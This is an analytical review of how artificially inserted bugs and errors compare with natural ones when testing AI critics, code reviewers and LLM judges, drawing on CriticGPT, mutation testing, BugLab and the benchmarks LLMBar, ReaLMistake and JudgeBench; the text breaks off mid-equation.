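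Length is another possible clue. In CriticGPT's training data, tampered answers averaged 396 tokens (pieces of words or code) and unaltered ones 313. The questions for the tampered answers were also longer, so contractors probably tampered with longer tasks rather than adding much code. A classifier could still use length to identify tampered answers unless its tampered and unaltered examples came from the same tasks.

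The critics did not depend on whatever the classifiers had learned. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A critic also has to explain the bug, and contractors compare its explanation with the recorded one, so flagging a line as odd isn't enough to score. An editing trace could still help a critic find the right line.

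### Critics did not help with competition code

The team ran another experiment in which neither a contractor nor an earlier rater had chosen the errors. They sampled many ChatGPT solutions to competition-style programming problems and used each problem's tests to find one that passed and one that failed. Contractors saw both solutions, with one critique of each, and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed. They could not run the code.

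Critiques did not significantly improve the contractors' choices. Contractors became less accurate as the problems got harder, with or without a critique. McAleese and colleagues suspect an imbalance of effort, since finding a passing solution to a hard problem took many samples, while the critic had one attempt at each review.

These failures are elicited errors, because the team chose problems that ChatGPT usually got wrong. They avoid the selection effect in the natural test set, since a test can expose a bug that no person has noticed. But the result doesn't show that CriticGPT's skill with inserted bugs fails to carry over to natural ones, because the problems were also harder, the contractors had less time and couldn't run code, and the critic was an early version without the search. The format was also more demanding than in the main experiments, where every answer had a bug. Here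 one of the two solutions was correct, and a convincing but false complaint about it could lead the contractor to the wrong choice.

McAleese and colleagues list the difference between inserted bugs and natural model errors as a key limitation of their work. They propose training models to insert the bugs, which they think could produce mistakes closer to those an AI assistant normally makes.

### Later work on bugs inserted by models

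Several groups have since taken up the idea, mostly in mathematics. Simply asking a model to insert errors has worked badly. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, tried a method based on CriticGPT's in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct put an error into a correct solution and then wrote a critique and a correction. They trained the same model on the results and measured how often its critiques led to a correct solution. That rate fell from 53.0% before training to 49.0% after training on 170,000 examples with inserted errors.

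Training on wrong solutions that other models had produced raised the score to 58.3%. With that method, the model also saw a correct solution while it wrote the training critiques, which was a separate advantage. Without a correct solution, training on critiques of real solutions gave about 55.1%, still well above the result with inserted errors. Tang and colleagues describe the inserted errors as simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and mixed-up variables.

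This differs from what McAleese and colleagues had in mind. The two-stage method did not include a check that a critic misses the bug, and the model inserting the errors had not been trained to do so. Other researchers had similar trouble with untrained models. In early trials for *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, models that had to insert an error often acknowledged the mistake as they made it, which left an obvious trace of the edit. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) reports that models often inserted bugs that were too simple and easy to notice. The researchers therefore trained a model on 10,310 pairs of correct and faulty programs written by people, though for a test of bug fixing and not for a critic.

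Another approach is to reward the model that inserts errors when it fools the critic. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), which McAleese and Leike co-wrote, is an early relative of this approach. It used grade-school mathematics and aimed to make solutions easier for people to check. *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea directly to training a critic. It started with two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One learned to turn a correct step in a solution into a wrong one, and the other learned to judge whether steps were correct.

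Chen and colleagues checked whether each altered step led to wrong answers by having a third model finish the solution many times from the original step and many times from the altered one. They kept the pair only if the model reached the right answer in at least 75% of its attempts from the original step and in none from the altered one. The critic then examined the altered step. If it caught the error, it gained a point and the inserting model lost one. If it missed the error, it lost a point and the inserting model gained one. The filter probably also makes the errors subtler, because it excludes any mistake that the third model corrects while finishing the solution.

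Chen and colleagues tested the critic on natural mistakes that models had made and people had labelled. Its average score on ProcessBench, a collection of such mistakes in mathematics, rose from 70.8% to 77.7% (guessing would give 50%). Among these studies, this is the best evidence that training on model-inserted errors can help with natural ones.

On DeltaBench, which contains much longer chains of reasoning, the critic's average rose from 54.9% to 60.5% after the contest, but only because it accepted more of the correct steps (68.2%, up from 45.9%). The share of wrong steps it caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%, so the version from before the contest would have been better for someone who wanted to miss as few errors as possible. Both models first learned from PRM800K, a large set of solutions in which people had marked right and wrong steps, so the inserting model had natural errors to imitate.

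The contest improved the critic only when the two models were fairly evenly matched. After one round, the inserting model fooled the newest critic only 13.2% of the time, and another round between those two lowered the critic's ProcessBench score from 76.8% to 72.0%. When Chen and colleagues instead used an older critic that the inserting model fooled 32.5% of the time, the score rose to 77.7%. OpenAI's contractors also faced newer critics as the project went on, but people can presumably think of new tricks more easily than a 7-billion-parameter model.

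*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) describes a similar contest between a model that inserts errors and a model that scores each step of a solution. The inserting model gained a point if the scorer missed its wrong step, got nothing if the scorer caught it, and lost a point if the altered step was still correct. The scorer also trained on errors from earlier versions of the inserting model, so that it would keep catching older kinds of error. When other models used the scorer to choose their steps, they solved on average 3.4 percentage points more problems than with the strongest earlier scorer. This is indirect evidence about natural errors, since the gain could come from catching more mistakes or from rejecting fewer good steps. The labels for altered steps came from an automatic comparison with a reference solution, which may have marked some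 correct but unusual steps as wrong.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* suggests that even a close imitation of natural errors may not be enough when a model has to check its own work. In a sample of Gemma 3's real multiplication mistakes, 99% matched one of 10,000 inserted mistakes digit for digit. Yet after training, the model recognised 83% of inserted mistakes and only 20% of those made by the version without that training. One plausible reason is that the faulty calculation behind a model's real mistake then seems to confirm it. A separate critic might do better if it doesn't share the weakness, but *Peer Pressure* (2026), which trains a code reviewer against a model that writes flawed code, warns that models from the same family tend to have related blind spots.

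Developers can often train code critics without inserting errors, because tests show which programs fail. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a critic according to how well its comments helped another model correct its own programs. *ExecuCritic* (2026) also uses the results of running the code to train its critic, and *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains on complete records of a coding agent's work. In all three, the errors come from models attempting the task. However, *ExecuCritic* needs runnable tests for every training task. OpenAI had used tampering because it wanted a method for long, open-ended tasks that have no such tests.

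*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) went back to inserted bugs, but used rules instead of a model to create them. The rules change one place in a correct program, for example by swapping a comparison or shifting a number by one, and tests confirm that the result is broken. This produced 7,358 bugs. To earn the full reward, the model has to supply an input on which the faulty program goes wrong, so noticing traces of the edit can help it locate the bug but isn't enough to earn that reward. Half of the training examples are correct programs, and the model gets no reward if it reports a bug in one of them. The held-out programs in this task contain the same kind of one-place changes, so results on them don't measure how well the skill transfers to natural bugs.

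OpenAI tested a later reviewer on real code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT, which Trębacz had also worked on, was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for practical use. The new reviewer can read a project's other files and run its code. People judged its comments on recent changes to public projects. To measure the detection rate, the team used problems in OpenAI's own code that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. The new reviewer found more of the known problems in human-written code than in code by Codex, the OpenAI coding model it was built from. The test has much the same selection effect as CriticGPT's natural set, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't use it to determine whether any new problem the reviewer reports is real.

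## Planted and real bugs as tests of bug finders

Long before language models reviewed code, software engineers were asking whether artificial errors can stand in for real ones. They wanted to know how well a program's tests catch faults, but nobody knows every fault in a program. So they made many copies of the program, put one small change into each, and counted how many copies failed the tests. They call this method mutation testing and each altered copy a mutant. The tests act as the judge, and the share of mutants they catch, called the mutation score, is a detection rate for inserted errors.

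The course notes *Lecture 2* illustrate this with a function that returns the smaller of two numbers:

```
int min(int a, int b) {
    if (a < b) return a;
    return b;
}
```

Suppose the only test checks that `min(1, 2)` gives 1. If a mutant has `>` in place of `<`, it returns 2 and the test catches it. If a mutant lacks the `if` line, it always returns `b`, and the test catches that too. A test with `min(2, 1)` would have missed it, because `b` is the smaller number there. A third mutant has `<=` in place of `<`. No test can catch it, because the change matters only when the two numbers are equal, and then either answer is right. Since such mutants aren't faults, engineers have to remove them by hand or accept a score that is too low.

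### Do tests that catch mutants also catch real faults?

*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, 2005) found that mutants resembled real faults, while faults inserted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. Nearly two decades later, the CriticGPT study also found that the bugs its contractors inserted were harder to detect than real ones. But the 2005 evidence was limited, because the real faults came from only one program, which had 5,905 lines of C and 38 faults.

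In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 357 real faults from five Java programs and 230,000 mutants. When developers fix a fault, they usually add a test that exposes it. If mutants are good substitutes for real faults, this new test should also catch some mutants that the older tests missed. It did so in 362 of 480 cases (75%). Part of the effect came from new tests that ran code the older tests had never reached. In the 258 cases where the new test reached no new code, it caught additional mutants 59% of the time, and only two on average.

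For 95 of the 357 faults, the new tests caught no additional mutants. Just and colleagues examined these faults and concluded that better mutation rules could cover 32 of them. They saw no suitable rule for the other 63. In 37 of those, the algorithm was wrong and the developers had to change or rewrite it. Such faults are hard to imitate by altering one operator in a correct program.

They also generated 35,141 test suites automatically. Suites that caught a real fault tended to have higher mutation scores, and the correlation was usually moderate or strong. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, argued that most of this correlation comes from suite size. A suite with more tests catches more mutants and more real faults, even if mutants and real faults have little else in common.

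One study took 231 real faults from Java programs and 68 from C programs, and drew 10,000 test suites of random sizes for each fault. Most correlations between a suite's mutation score (the share of planted bugs, or mutants, it detects) and its success in catching the real fault were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of equal size, they fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, so the rest mostly added noise to the score.

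A high mutation score was still worth having. Among suites of equal size, Papadakis and colleagues compared the top 10% by mutation score with suites picked at random. The top suites caught real faults more often, by 11% on average for the Java programs and 46% for the C programs. (These averages leave out the faults for which the difference was not statistically significant, which were 93 of the Java faults and 9 of the C faults.)

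The same problem could affect tests of AI judges. If a study compares weak and strong models, their detection rates on inserted and natural errors will probably correlate, because strong models find more of both. That correlation wouldn't show whether inserted errors can distinguish two judges of similar strength, which is usually what someone choosing a judge needs to know.

### Bug finders that learned from inserted bugs

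Before language models became the standard tool for finding bugs, researchers trained smaller neural networks to do it. Real bugs were scarce, so they mostly trained and tested these networks on inserted ones. *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) introduced BugLab, which trains one model to insert bugs and another to find them.

The inserting model, called the selector, picks a change from a fixed list. It can swap one variable for another, exchange two arguments of a function, or alter an operator or a simple value. The detector then has to point to the change and undo it, or answer that the code has no bug. The two models take turns. The selector alters each function in five ways, the detector trains on the altered and unaltered versions, and the selector then trains to choose the changes that the detector handled worst. In symbols,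 the aim is

$$\max_{\phi}\,\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim S_\phi(s)}\big[L_\theta(s_c,\,c^{-1})\big],$$

where $s$ is a function from the training code, $c$ is the change that the selector $S_\phi$ picks, $s_c$ is the altered function and $c^{-1}$ is the repair. The loss $L_\theta$ is high when the detector fails to predict the repair. The detector tries to make it small and the selector tries to make it large. The later contests for training mathematics critics have much the same structure.

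Allamanis and colleagues tested the detector on 761,445 functions, nine in ten of which had one random change. They also collected 2,374 real bugs from the histories of Python packages, keeping only bugs that a change on their list could have produced. The best detector gave the right answer, including the repair, for 70.3% of the functions in the first set and 26.4% of the real bugs. The table shows how often it located each type of bug.

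| Type of bug | Share of random bugs | Share of real bugs | Random bugs located | Real bugs located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong variable | 58.6% | 53.8% | 84.9% | 35.3% |
| Wrong comparison | 8.2% | 17.1% | 83.9% | 33.7% |
| Swapped arguments | 8.4% | 11.9% | 85.0% | 33.2% |
| Wrong Boolean operator | 2.2% | 8.1% | 71.8% | 27.6% |
| Wrong value | 11.6% | 3.7% | 71.7% | 21.6% |
| Wrong binary operator | 2.4% | 3.4% | 83.0% | 27.2% |
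| Wrong assignment | 8.5% | 1.9% | 96.1% | 20.0% |

The detector located about 84% of the random bugs but about 33% of the real ones. If the random set had matched the real bugs' mix of types, and the detector had located each type of random bug at the same rate, it would have located 83%. The mix of types therefore explains less than one point of the roughly 50-point gap, so a test builder would have gained almost nothing by matching the proportions perfectly.

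Bugs within these broad types can still differ a lot. A random swap may put a variable where no programmer would have used it, and the names alone may reveal the error. Allamanis and colleagues also suspect that developers fix most real bugs of these kinds when they first run their code. The real bugs in the test set had escaped that check, so they were probably harder to find than average. This selection effect is the opposite of the one in CriticGPT's natural set, although someone eventually noticed and fixed these bugs too.

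Training on the selector's harder bugs instead of random ones raised the detector's score on real bugs from 21.2% to 24.2%. Its score on random bugs barely changed, from 69.4% to 69.6%, so a test using only random bugs would have shown almost no benefit from the selector.

The selector's bugs were also harder to find than random ones, but no more typical of real bugs. Swapped arguments made up 23.8% of its bugs, twice their share of real bugs, while wrong comparisons made up only 7.4%, less than half their share. Allamanis and colleagues describe its output as "hard to find, but not necessarily realistic". Some of its changes had no effect on the program, like the `<=` mutant above, and the detector apparently learned to "repair" such harmless code. The team checked 1,000 of the detector's warnings about published Python packages and found that 19 were real bugs.

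In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) showed that two separate problems cause such disappointing results. They trained a model to detect wrong variables, and it was almost perfect on a test with inserted bugs. When they replaced the inserted bugs with real ones, precision (the share of warnings that are correct) dropped by 7% and the detection rate by 56%. They then added a large amount of sound code, because real projects contain far more sound functions than buggy ones, and precision fell to 3%.

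The low precision is mostly due to how rare the bugs are. One of their test sets has 336 functions with a wrong variable and 61,539 sound ones. A detector trained only on inserted bugs flagged 35% of the buggy functions, and its reported precision implies that it flagged about 5% of the sound ones. With equal numbers of each, 87% of its warnings would have been correct, but with the actual numbers, 3% were. Realistic errors therefore aren't enough to predict how a bug finder will perform in use. The test also needs a realistic proportion of sound functions, or at least a false-alarm rate from which readers can work out the precision.

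He and colleagues then trained the detector in two phases, first on 147,409 inserted bugs and as many sound functions, and then on 626 real bugs and 118,888 sound functions. Its precision was 65% and its detection rate 14%. When they used inserted bugs in the second phase too, with the same proportion of sound code, precision was 36% and the detection rate 6%. A few hundred real bugs therefore helped a lot, even after training on almost 150,000 inserted ones. But a detector trained only on the real bugs never reported a bug of this type.

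### Language models reviewing code

Current language models encode far more information about code than these detectors did, so the old gaps are poor evidence of how large the gaps are today. Two studies from 2026 still found gaps in the same direction.

*RTLReviewBench* (2026) offers the cleaner comparison, using code that describes the circuits of a chip. Each of 42 designs had a correct version, a version with a natural bug written by a language model, and a mutant. Twelve models reviewed every version, which gives 504 reviews of each kind. The models missed 28 of the natural bugs and 9 of the mutants. The detection rates were 94% and 98%, but about three times as many natural bugs as mutants went undetected.

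Ten of the twelve models showed the same pattern, but they all reviewed the same 42 designs, so a few difficult designs could account for many of the misses. The paper suggests that the pattern arises because a mutant changes one visible symbol, while a natural bug is part of code that a model generated to look right.

The reviewers' more common failure was rejecting correct designs, 22% of the time in one condition and 21% in the other. Both conditions used the same correct designs, so changing the bugs could not have revealed much about this problem. *RTLReviewBench* also reports that reviewers at first seemed to have a blind spot for bugs from one fine-tuned model, with most missing 30 to 50% of them. It attributes this to flaws in the simulations used to label designs as faulty. The same problem can distort any comparison of natural and inserted errors in which one set has less reliable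 labels.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a far larger gap. It tested five models on proposed code changes and scored them by F1, which combines precision and detection rate into one number from 0 to 1. The score was 0.847 with inserted bugs and 0.066 on real samples alone. According to the paper, the inserted bugs were short (a median of five lines), of familiar kinds and limited to one per sample, and the real bugs had none of these properties.

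The ratio of almost 13 to 1 is a poor estimate of how much insertion matters, because the real bugs were in different code. F1 also fell by a factor of 15 on large code changes, so if the real samples were larger, size could explain much of the gap. Some bugs may have been impossible to find from the material provided. Four of the models found none of the performance bugs, such as database queries that slow down with a lot of data, and the fifth found 4.5%. According to the paper, recognising these bugs requires information about the scale of the data, which a code change doesn't contain.

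Scores on real bugs also vary widely between tests. The best agent that Yang and colleagues tested caught most of the known bugs, while the best agent in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) caught about a third of the known defects. In *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), no agent reached 21%. These studies differ in their tasks as well as in their agents and models.

Yang and colleagues gave the agents one proposed change at a time, while Paina and colleagues gave them whole projects as they stood at the start of 2025. The known errors were the 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 projects fixed over the next 18 months. The agents found under 1% of these bugs when asked to audit a whole project at once. Splitting each project into small groups of files raised that share about tenfold, and the best configuration found 20.8%.

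At most 8.1% of an agent's findings matched a bug on the list, but most of the unmatched findings seem to be real bugs rather than false alarms. A panel of other models confirmed 84% of those it examined, and Paina and colleagues, who graded 180 findings themselves, mostly agreed with the panel. The maintainers had not fixed those bugs, or not yet. Even a perfect bug finder, reporting exactly the bugs that the maintainers would fix within five to ten years, would have reached a precision of only 26 to 47%. The list also contains errors. The team checked 100 entries by hand and rejected 12.

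The agents and the maintainers also found different kinds of bug. Local faults such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. For code that failed to handle some kinds of input, the shares were 8% and 18%. Mutation rules mostly produce faults of the local kind, so a test made of mutants may concentrate on what agents already look for. (That isn't certain, since an agent can report many faults of one type and still miss most of them.)

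Agents that reported more findings found more of the known bugs, with a correlation of 0.94, while precision barely changed. This is similar to the size problem that Papadakis and colleagues found in test suites. A detection rate on real bugs may therefore reflect how many findings an agent reports as well as how well it recognises bugs.

### The same model's deliberate and accidental bugs

Most comparisons of inserted and natural bugs also change who made the bug. *BugPilot* avoids this by having one coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, produce both kinds. In one condition, the agent had to break a project on purpose. In the other, it had to add a feature, and the team kept the result if the project's existing tests failed. If the tests passed, the agent had to keep changing the code until something broke, so the bugs from this second condition are elicited errors.

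Three models then tried to repair the bugs. Each model received a description of the problem, so the task did not test whether it could notice the bug.

| Model | Deliberate bugs repaired | Accidental bugs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.4% | 18.5% |

The accidental bugs were harder than the deliberate ones for the two stronger models but easier for GPT-4o, so which kind is harder depends on the model being tested. The accidental bugs also came with much larger code changes, averaging 4,376 tokens in 4.2 files, against 435 tokens in 1.3 files for the deliberate ones. The amount of new code may have caused more of the difficulty than the kind of mistake did.

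Most of the bugs the agent inserted on purpose involved either faulty record-keeping inside the program or data that two parts of the program shared by mistake. The contractor's `[[]] * n` bug in the CriticGPT study is of the second kind. The accidental bugs were spread more evenly across types, much like bugs in human-written code.

*Tricky²* (Granger, Khati and colleagues, 2026) combines human and AI-made bugs in the same programs. It starts with 3,043 faulty programs that people had submitted to programming competitions and 1,361 corrected ones. GPT-5 and OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b each added one bug to every program. This produced three sets of programs that share the same tests: one with only human bugs, one with only AI-made bugs and one with both.

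The AI-made bugs are inserted errors, although the paper presents them as errors that originate from language models. Granger and colleagues say natural errors would be more realistic but that they could not collect enough of them. They checked that the altered programs had no syntax errors, but this doesn't guarantee that every change made a correct program wrong.

In a trial with 135 difficult problems, a model repaired programs with only human bugs or only AI-made bugs more often than programs with both. It repaired none of the mixed C++ programs. Granger and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of bug interact, for example by hiding each other. This may be true, but a mixed program has at least two bugs to fix, so the success rate would probably be lower even if the bugs didn't interact. A fairer control would be programs with two human bugs or two AI-made ones.

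### Errors that look natural in the wrong proportions

A test builder might try to check whether inserted errors are realistic by asking people whether they look real. Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, did this with mistakes in beginners' programs. They had 74,080 different faulty submissions for 37 exercises in a university course. Five language models wrote programs for the same exercises, and each program had exactly one logical error that a student might make.

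Two of the researchers then judged 205 real submissions and 196 simulated ones from the best setup, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and several rounds of revision. They didn't know which were which. They mistook 164 of the simulated programs (83.7%) for human work. On a plausibility scale from 1 to 5, the simulated errors averaged 4.27 and the real ones 3.78.

The 83.7% figure is less informative than it looks, because the paper doesn't report how often the judges took real submissions for human work. A rate of 84% would mean they could not tell the two apart, while 99% would mean they had some ability to. Also, only one person judged each program, unless that person was unsure.

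The scoring scale and the models' instructions explain the plausibility scores. The scale gave higher scores to errors that looked like one identifiable misconception, and the models were told to make exactly one error. Real students often made several at once, or chose an approach that could not work. The faults in 28.3% of the real submissions fitted none of the named types, compared with 7.1% of the simulated ones. Faulty conditions made up 46.4% of the simulated errors and 24.9% of the real ones. Boundary errors, such as stopping a loop one step too early, made up 21.9% of the simulated errors and 12.2% of the real ones.

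Each error in a test set can look natural even when the set has the wrong mix of errors. A checker that caught every faulty condition and every boundary error but nothing else would find 68% of the simulated errors and 37% of the real ones, and inspecting individual programs would not reveal the problem. BugLab's results show that the reverse can also happen, since correcting the mix there would have left almost the whole gap in place. A test builder therefore has to check both the individual errors and the mix.

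Keramati and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 produced a more realistic pattern of errors when its instructions described common student mistakes and how often students make them. Writing such instructions requires first collecting and classifying many real errors.

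## LLMBar, ReaLMistake and JudgeBench: three ways to collect wrong answers for judges

Tests can show that a program is wrong, but most other text has no such check. Anyone testing a judge on answers to general questions and instructions has to find both wrong answers and proof that they are wrong. Three benchmarks do this in different ways. LLMBar, from 2023, consists mostly of pairs in which the worse answer looks like the better one. ReaLMistake, from 2024, contains real errors that models made on tasks designed to cause them. JudgeBench, also from 2024, pairs a right and a wrong answer that one model gave to the same question.

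### LLMBar: attractive answers that miss the instruction

Each of LLMBar's 419 items has an instruction and two answers, only one of which does what the instruction asks. In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) wanted pairs with an objectively better answer, because people often disagree about which answer is better in ordinary preference data. Two experts agreed 94% of the time on a sample of 80 LLMBar pairs.

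The natural part has 100 pairs, taken from collections of answers that people had already compared. The team discarded many pairs with no real difference and edited others. In one pair, the instruction was to invert the sentence "The trees were covered with snow." One answer negated the sentence, and the other swapped the trees and the snow. The team reworded the instruction to ask for a syntactic inversion, replaced the second answer with the correct "Covered with snow were the trees," and left the first, wrong answer unchanged.

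The adversarial part has 319 pairs. In 134 of them, the bad answer is a good answer to a different question. The team searched for a similar instruction, took the answer already on record for it, and set this beside a weaker model's answer to the original instruction. One instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The good answer is "96", and the bad one explains the general formula. (The weaker model had actually answered 144, so the team removed a natural error to build this item.)

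For another 92 pairs, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction and ChatGPT answered it. For example, a question about the phrase "smaller fish to fry" comes with an explanation of "bigger fish to fry". For 47 pairs, the team asked GPT-4 for an answer that looked correct but was unhelpful, and they made the last 46 pairs by hand. To keep only difficult pairs, they showed candidates to four ChatGPT-based judges in both orders and dropped any pair for which most of the eight verdicts were correct.

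### Do the two parts rank judges in the same order?

Zeng and colleagues tested the same judges on both parts. The table gives the accuracy with their simplest prompt, averaged over both orders of the answers. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Natural | Adversarial | Adversarial: same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 73.1% | 89.0% |
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | 82.5% | 39.0% | 47.7% |
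| PaLM 2 | 82.0% | 60.7% | 75.5% |
| ChatGPT, June 2023 | 79.0% | 32.0% | 53.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 77.0% | 32.6% | 75.3% |
| Falcon 180B | 76.0% | 47.6% | 39.7% |

GPT-4 came first on both parts of LLMBar, but the order below it changed. PaLM 2 and the March version of ChatGPT were half a point apart on the natural part and almost 22 points apart on the adversarial part. Falcon was last on the natural part and third on the adversarial part. The rank correlation across the six judges is about 0.5, but the natural part has only 100 pairs, so most of the differences between the judges below GPT-4 on that part could be due to chance.

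Some of the reordering comes from how the team selected the pairs. They kept a pair only if the ChatGPT judges got no more than half of their verdicts right, so ChatGPT was almost bound to score badly. Llama 2 did about as badly even though the pairs weren't filtered against it, perhaps because both models rate the same features highly. Falcon's third place isn't a sign of skill, because it changed its verdict with the order of the answers in 60% of the adversarial pairs, and each of those counts as half right. When its verdict stayed the same, it was right about 44% of the time.

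The difficulty also depended on how the team had made the bad answer. ChatGPT and Llama 2 did best on the 47 pairs in which GPT-4 had written a deliberately unhelpful answer, and worst on the 134 in which the bad answer was taken from another question. The June version of ChatGPT got 43.6% of the first kind right and 17.9% of the second. For GPT-4, a better prompt with general rules, a short list of criteria and a reference answer reversed the order. Its accuracy rose from 64.2% to 85.4% on the answers taken from other questions and fell from 76.6% to 72.3% on the deliberately unhelpful ones.

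Judges often noticed what was wrong with the bad answer and chose it anyway. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts on the adversarial part. In 64 of them, the judge had accurately described the worse answer's weaknesses. Having GPT-4o-mini score each answer without seeing the other raised its accuracy from 68% to 78%. The adversarial part therefore measures how well judges resist a tempting answer as well as how well they detect faults.

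Current judges do only a little better. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reports scores on the whole of LLMBar of 91.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking and 89.6% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning. It doesn't report the natural and adversarial pairs separately, but Opus must have got at least about 89% of the adversarial pairs right, because that is the figure if it made no mistakes on the natural ones. In 2023, GPT-4 with its best prompt scored 84% on the adversarial pairs, counting each pair equally.

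This is partly because there is little room for improvement, since experts agreed on 95% of the adversarial pairs they checked. Subramanian's prompt also told judges to put correctness ahead of following instructions, which may have led them to misjudge some pairs in which the bad answer is true but beside the point. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes the quality differences in LLMBar as coarse-grained, but small judges still miss many of them. In *VERA* (2026), trained judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 65% and 70% on the adversarial part.

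### ReaLMistake: tasks that make models fail

Kamoi and colleagues wanted errors that models had actually made. School mathematics was too easy for models to produce many, and tasks that need expert knowledge or very long texts would have been too hard for people to check. So they designed three tasks that were difficult for models but that people could verify.

In the first task, the model writes a mathematics problem and its solution to meet two to four requirements, such as using a given phrase or only whole numbers. GPT-4 drew up these requirements from existing exam questions. The second task is to check every piece of information in a claim against evidence. The third is to answer a factual question, or to reject it if it contains a mistake. GPT-4 had put false numbers, nouns or modifiers into many of these questions. ReaLMistake therefore uses inserted errors in its questions, but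 judges have to find the errors that the models made in response.

The design produced errors in about 62% of GPT-4's answers on each task and about 80% of Llama 2 70B's. It also affected which kinds of error appeared. In the mathematics task, 57% of GPT-4's answers broke a requirement and 25% contained faulty reasoning, as one might expect from a task built around a list of requirements.

The judges saw one answer at a time and had to say whether it contained an error. The table gives their detection rates on GPT-4's answers, averaged over four prompts. The last column shows the percentage of flagged answers that did contain an error, averaged over the three tasks. A judge that flagged answers at random would score about 62% on this measure.

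| Judge | Mathematics problems | Fact checks | Flawed questions | Correct warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 50% | 61% | 57% | 63% |
| Llama 2 13B | 52% | 73% | 81% | 62% |
| Llama 2 70B | 75% | 83% | 79% | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 4% | 45% | 45% | 47% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 35% | 44% | 30% | 66% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 50% | 61% | 54% | 69% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 23% | 17% | 9% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64% | 37% | 19% | 67% |
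| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42% | 39% | 32% | 75% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 36% | 39% | 26% | 83% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 48% | 7% | 12% | 91% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 60% | 12% | 13% | 91% |
| Human experts | 82% | 96% | 86% | 97% |

Llama 2 70B has the highest detection rate of any model on the fact checks, but its figures imply that it also flagged about 85% of the sound answers. The newer GPT-4 flagged about 1% of them. Kamoi and colleagues found that stronger models gave more reliable warnings but missed more errors. Changing the wording of the prompt or the order of the two possible verdicts did little to raise the strong models' detection rates.

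GPT-4's errors were harder to find than Llama 2's. On Llama 2's answers, the newer GPT-4 caught 87%, 55% and 62% of the errors in the three tasks, and the experts caught nearly all of them. Llama 2's mistakes were probably cruder. The newer GPT-4 may also have shared some of the misunderstandings that caused the older version's mistakes, since Claude 3 Opus caught a larger share of Llama 2's errors than of GPT-4's only in the mathematics task.

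These detection rates are out of date, because all twelve judges date from early 2024 or before. Results on BIG-Bench Mistake, another collection of errors that a model really made, give some idea of the progress since then. The judge has to find the first wrong step in tasks such as word sorting and arithmetic. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that models without extended reasoning do poorly on all five tasks, while reasoning models come close to the maximum on some. Kamoi and colleagues criticised such tasks as unlike practical work, so this progress may not carry over fully to the errors in ReaLMistake.

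### JudgeBench: a right and a wrong answer from one model

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) started with difficult questions that had a recorded solution and an automatic way to check answers. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions that it got right at least once and wrong at least once. This produced 350 pairs of one right and one wrong answer: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

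Both answers in a pair come from the same model and respond to the same question, so they differ only because the model chooses words with some randomness. A judge therefore can't pick the right one by recognising a stronger model's style or by favouring its own. Nobody edited either answer, so neither contains traces of editing. A wrong answer might still be longer or more hesitant than a right one, but such clues come with the natural error itself, so a judge could also use them outside the test.

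Avoiding edits matters because rewriting an answer can by itself change a judge's verdict. In Subramanian's study, the large general-purpose judges kept their original verdict only 9 to 42% of the time when the better answer was rewritten in an angry, fearful or sad tone.

The automatic checks sometimes rejected a correct answer because of its formatting, so a judge could have scored points by preferring the tidier answer. Tan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini check the answers as well and removed those on which the two checks disagreed.

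The method only works for questions with checkable answers, which excludes advice, essays and most summaries. The label also covers only the final result, so an answer that reaches the right option through bad reasoning counts as right. It doesn't record where a wrong answer goes wrong, so the benchmark can't be used to score a critic's explanation.

Another cost is a selection effect. Suppose the model gets a question wrong with probability $p$ on each of $k$ independent attempts. The question stays in the benchmark with probability

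$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k .$$

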